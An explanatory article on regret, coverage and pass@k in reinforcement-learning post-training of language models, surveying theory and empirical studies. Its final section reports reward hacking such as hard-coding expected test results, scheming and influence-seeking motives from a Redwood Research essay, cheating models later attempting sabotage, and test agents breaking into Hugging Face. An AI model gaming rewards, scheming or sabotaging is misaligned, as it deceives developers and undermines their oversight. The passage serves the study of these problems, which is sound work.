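A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which is called pretraining, and then often improve it with reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The model that reinforcement learning starts from is called the base model.

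### The four measures for text

The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each action adds its token to the text, so the states branch like the 20-move tree, but with around 100,000 choices at each step instead of two. After 1,000 steps there are $100{,}000^{1000}=10^{5000}$ possible texts for a single prompt. A training run that generated a billion responses of this length would visit at most $10^{12}$ states. The premise of the large-state-space objection therefore holds even more clearly for language models than for board games.

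Start-state regret averages over prompts, since every episode begins with one. Training-distribution regret averages over the training prompts and everything the model and its earlier versions wrote in reply. Own-visitation regret averages over the prompts the finished model receives and its own replies. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over every prompt a user could write, followed by any beginning of a reply, including beginnings the model would never write.

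A checker makes start-state regret easy to measure. If a problem has a correct answer that fits within the length limit, the best possible return is 1, so the model's regret on that problem is 1 minus its probability of answering correctly. Pass@1 is the average of this probability over a set of problems, so a model with a pass@1 of 60% on such problems has an average start-state regret of 0.40.

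Own-visitation regret is usually close to the failure rate. A wrong reasoning step has a one-step gap of 0 if it can still be corrected, because $V^*$ is the value when every later token is optimal. The gap is positive only at the token that puts a correct answer out of reach, which tends to come near the end. If the model fails 40% of the time and that token is always the 990th of 1,000, own-visitation regret is $0.99\times0.40=0.396$.

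Worst-case regret is 1 if there is even one problem the model never solves, so it is almost useless for comparing models. The share of problems with regret close to 1 is more informative, and researchers can estimate it by asking a model each question many times.

Users seldom send exactly the prompts that developers used in training. This makes the coverage ratio of user prompts to training prompts infinite, so low regret in use depends on how well the model generalises.

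### A penalty that changes the optimum

Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, write the objective as

$$J_\beta(\pi)=J(\pi)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the average reward over prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much more likely the trained model's responses are under the trained model than under the base model, as an average of logarithms. Foster and colleagues compute regret against the policy that maximises this whole expression.

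That policy multiplies the base model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, a problem has one correct response, and the base model gives it once in a million attempts. The factor for the correct response is $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, which raises its probability to only about 2.2%. This policy has no regret on the penalised objective, but its regret on the reward alone is 0.98. A policy that always gives the correct response has no regret on the reward alone, but its penalty is 1.38, so its regret on the penalised objective is 0.38.

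If the base model gives the correct response 1% of the time instead, the penalised optimum gives it 99.6% of the time and the two standards nearly agree. They come apart on the problems that the base model almost never solves, so any claim of low regret on such problems has to name the objective. (Errors in a learned reward model, which Fluri and colleagues studied in 2025, are a separate problem, because they concern the reward and not the policy's shortfall on it.)

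### What the base model has to supply

Random tokens would practically never form a correct proof. Reinforcement learning works on language models because pretraining has already made good responses far more likely than that. To say how much more likely, theorists apply the coverage ratio to whole responses:

$$C(\pi^*,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

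where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response and $\pi^*$ the optimal policy. If the optimal policy always gives a response that the base model gives once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio is 10,000, and it takes about that many samples from the base model to see the response.

Foster and colleagues study what a learner needs to get its average regret over prompts below some $\varepsilon$. They separately count the responses it submits for a reward and the responses it samples from a model. Good coverage is necessary to keep the number of samples low, but not the number of rewards. XPO, a method that deliberately tries unfamiliar responses, needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rewards however poor the coverage, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a response. But nobody knows whether XPO can be run in a reasonable time.

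Their lower bound says that a learner must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or, in the worst case, draw a number of samples of the order of

$$\min\bigl\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C\bigr\}.$$

The proof uses one prompt with one hidden good response. The learner can find this response by sampling from the base model about $C$ times, or by trying adjusted versions of the model until one happens to favour it, which takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$.

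Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and a number of samples polynomial in $C$. It draws many responses but requests rewards only for those whose features differ enough from the ones it has already scored. Some of the search is left until the resulting policy is used, when it may have to draw on the order of $C$ samples from the base model for every answer.

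These theorems cover only policies that adjust the base model through a fixed list of features. Within that class, Foster and colleagues show that the learner can explore token by token when the optimal policy has a suitable token-by-token form, and this can make the ratio much smaller. For example, a base model that picks the right token 90% of the time at each of 1,000 steps produces the whole right response with a probability of about $10^{-46}$. The ratio is then about $10^{46}$ for whole responses and 1.1 for each token.

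A maximum over all responses is also a harsh standard, for the same reason that the largest error was in dynamic programming. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace it with a probability. Their coverage profile is the share of a comparator's responses that the pretrained model $\hat\pi$ makes at least $N$ times less likely:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Bigl[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\Bigr].$$

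Suppose that 90% of the comparator's responses are 100 times less likely under the pretrained model and the other 10% are a million times less likely. The largest ratio is a million, but the profile at $N=1{,}000$ is only 0.1.

Chen and colleagues prove that this profile determines how well "best-of-N" performs. This method draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With around $N$ samples, its shortfall against the comparator is on the order of $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, so in the example about a thousand samples would bring it to roughly 0.1. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

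One reason to expect this is that a model trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, learns nothing from a prompt if all its sampled responses fail. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely, but if they all fail, they all have the average reward. With groups of 16, a model that succeeds 3.5% of the time gets at least one success in 43% of groups, while a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time gets at least one in 8% of groups.

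*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded models for producing a target quotation, with no partial credit. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned the behaviour after 40 steps without progress, while one that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned it. The second model was also much smaller, so the experiment does not establish precisely what initial success rate is needed for learning.

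*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that improving much on the base model can take exponentially many rewards in the worst case. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an upper bound on the number of samples one algorithm needs. The bound grows with the 5/4 power of a coverage number for the base model, so a coverage number 16 times larger makes the bound 32 times larger.

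*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) cites Foster and colleagues' lower bound as part of the evidence for a "ceiling" on present methods. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which limits how efficiently a learner can find a response that the base model rarely gives. The theorem does not show that such a response is unreachable, or how often real problems resemble the hidden-response problem in the proof.

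### Does training find answers that the base model lacks?

To test this, researchers measure pass@k, the fraction of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. At large $k$, pass@k is roughly the share of problems that the model solves at least some of the time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves the first and never the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Average regret falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but worst-case regret rises from 0.9 to 1.

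In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared released base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

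With enough attempts, a model might reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the responses to the hardest problems the models solved. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 with a success rate below 5%, and for 24 of them at least one response contained valid reasoning.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already give, and does not supply new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation) raised the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k) at every k tested.

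Yue and colleagues' data also help show how close the trained models come to maximising reward. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. If every problem had a reachable correct answer, regret on the training prompts was still 0.575 at the end of the run. They also compared six algorithms on test problems of the same kind. Each trained model's pass@1 was 43 to 44 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

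That difference is a regret against a restricted comparator: a policy that always correctly answers each problem the base model can solve within 256 attempts. Such a policy would score exactly the base model's pass@256, so these models had a regret of more than 0.4 against it. A few hundred samples from the base model contain the missing answers, so this part of the shortfall arose because training had not made those answers likely enough, rather than because regions of the state space were unvisited.

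### ProRL and a game with new rules

The main counterclaim came from ProRL (2025), which reported that a model trained for longer solved kinds of puzzle on which its base model did poorly. The training penalised distance from the base model and reset the reference model from time to time.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. They point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some positive probability, so strictly no answer is absent from the base model. They therefore test whether an answer appears within a fixed number of attempts. Even 8,192 failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that the chance of success on each attempt is below about 0.04%.

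Some of ProRL's largest gains were in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, it was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both solved every problem with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with the base model's 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL still scored higher than the base model at the largest number of attempts shown.

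The table shows the number of questions that only one of the two models solved. The last row comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications for programs, with up to 256 attempts per problem.

| Trained model | Solved only after reinforcement learning | Solved only before it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 | Wu and colleagues |
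| Skywork-OR1-7B | 26 | 86 | Wu and colleagues |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 16 | 23 | Wu and colleagues |
| AuXSpec-27B-RL | 33 | 1 | *AuXSpec* |

In *AuXSpec*, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, while its starting model solved 85.7%. The difference was still shrinking as the number of attempts grew, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test by turning a computer game about building robot-sorting factories into a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a base model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning.

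Ordinary training with a reward of 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise made no progress, as expected when every response fails. Sun and colleagues therefore began with a different reward, the share of tests that a program passes. Training with this reward alone soon stalled, with almost no fully correct programs, but it improved the model enough for it to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 further steps the model succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

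Each step involved 768 responses, so at a success rate of 0.01%, 450 steps would produce about 35 correct programs. A long stretch of apparent failure can therefore still contain some successes to learn from. The result fits the theory of coverage, because partial credit made progress possible before the model could write a complete solution. It is evidence against the claim that the base model sets a fixed limit, but not against the claim that training with an all-or-nothing reward works only if the base model sometimes succeeds. Sun and colleagues say that training can sharpen old skills or produce new ones, depending on the reward, the data and the difficulty of the task.

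### Newer tests of the crossover

Studies from the autumn of 2026 cast doubt on some of the original evidence without overturning it. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, notes that scores for neighbouring values of $k$ come from the same responses, so their errors are correlated. Separate error bars at each $k$ therefore cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang instead requires clear evidence, valid for all values of $k$ at once, that the trained model is ahead at one value and behind at a larger one. Of nine released models tested at the usual length limits, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for testing nine models.

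The length limit distorts the comparison because a response cut off before its final answer counts as wrong. With 8,000 tokens per response, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters reached the limit in 30.6% of its responses, compared with 12.2% for a trained version. Yang therefore ran a new test with 32,000 tokens per response and 1,060 competition problems absent from one model's training data. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them ProRL, fell behind their base model, starting somewhere between 10 and 60 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss within 128 attempts.

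Where the loss was real, it came from a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Average regret on the pair fell from 0.89 to 0.59, but regret on the second problem rose to 1. Yang found that 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve ended up like the second one, with the trained model repeatedly giving the same wrong answer. Even when given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the trained model usually failed to finish it.

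Yang also trained several versions of a single base model and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained on worked solutions instead of with GRPO stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with their starting models, all of which already wrote out long chains of reasoning. It divided each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. The third part also subtracts the reverse case, in which only the starting model succeeds.

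At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in models with up to 7 billion parameters. On selected problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, however, the starting models reached 80%. The same policy can therefore have very different regret under different length limits, because the number of tokens left is part of the state.

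Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Even this may overstate the gain, because eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five still counted as newly solved after further sampling and a reading of the responses. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment on 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

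Other kinds of task and training give different results. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to carry out searches over several steps, and its best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. *KARL* presents this as evidence of new abilities, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out the base model overtaking the trained one with more attempts. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, which make random changes to a model's parameters and keep what scores well. In one model family, the base models overtook the versions trained by reinforcement learning at large $k$, but not those trained by evolution strategies. So the loss of rare answers is probably caused by particular algorithms and can be avoided while raising average reward.

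*Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions that pass@k is only one measure of what a base model can do. Pass@k counts only complete solutions, and a model that never writes one may still be able to carry out each step. The robot-sorting puzzles may be an example, since partial credit was enough to get training started.

The dispute is about which policies to compare the trained model with when measuring regret. A correct answer that neither the base model nor training ever produces is like the undiscovered prize in the tree, and missing it adds to regret only if the comparison includes all policies. On most of the mathematics problems in these studies, this choice matters less than one might expect, because the base model can often find the answer and the trained model's regret comes largely from not giving it every time.

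### Reward-seeking outside the training distribution

Pass@k describes what a model can do, while the dispute over Turner's essay was about what a model would do if reward and the intended task came apart. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, sets out several motives that could produce nearly the same behaviour in training:

- A reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode.
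- A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the rewards that follow its current action, since in basic policy-gradient training these determine how strongly the action is reinforced.
- An influence-seeker wants developers to select and deploy it, even at the cost of some reward.
- A schemer wants deployment as a means to a further, long-term goal.
- A "kludge" is a mixture of other motives that together lead to high-scoring behaviour.

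Language models usually receive reward only at the end of an episode. In that case, the total reward after each action equals the reward for the whole episode, so a reward-seeker and a return-on-the-action seeker behave identically and have the same regret in every training state.

The essay proposes an "honest test" to tell some of these motives apart. Developers truthfully offer the model full control over its own training inside an isolated computer system. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, as one would expect from Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, and so have little regret in that state. An influence-seeker should decline, because accepting might stop developers from deploying it, and so have a great deal of regret there.

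The test works only if the model believes the offer. A reward-seeker might suspect that developers would interrupt it and train it not to accept. If developers trained on such tests, the model could learn to distrust them, or training could favour an influence-seeker, which is harder to notice.

Redwood Research's account is about motive and does not measure regret. Redwood assumes that training leaves models close to the highest achievable score, but acknowledges that nobody knows how close. The regret of 0.575 on training problems in the experiment by Yue and colleagues does not rule out reward-seeking, because a model may seek reward that it cannot reliably earn.

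The essay distinguishes these motives from reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward in a way its developers did not intend, such as writing the expected test results into a program. A successful hack has zero regret under the checker's reward but may have the maximum possible regret under the reward the developers intended.

Anthropic, an AI developer, reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its real programming environments later misbehaved in quite different situations, including by attempting sabotage. The study measured how often the models misbehaved, not regret or motive. Sabotage may be equally common in a model that seeks reward and in one that has picked up a general habit of breaking rules.

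METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked. This finding about motive does not show how much reward the agents gained or lost by what they did.
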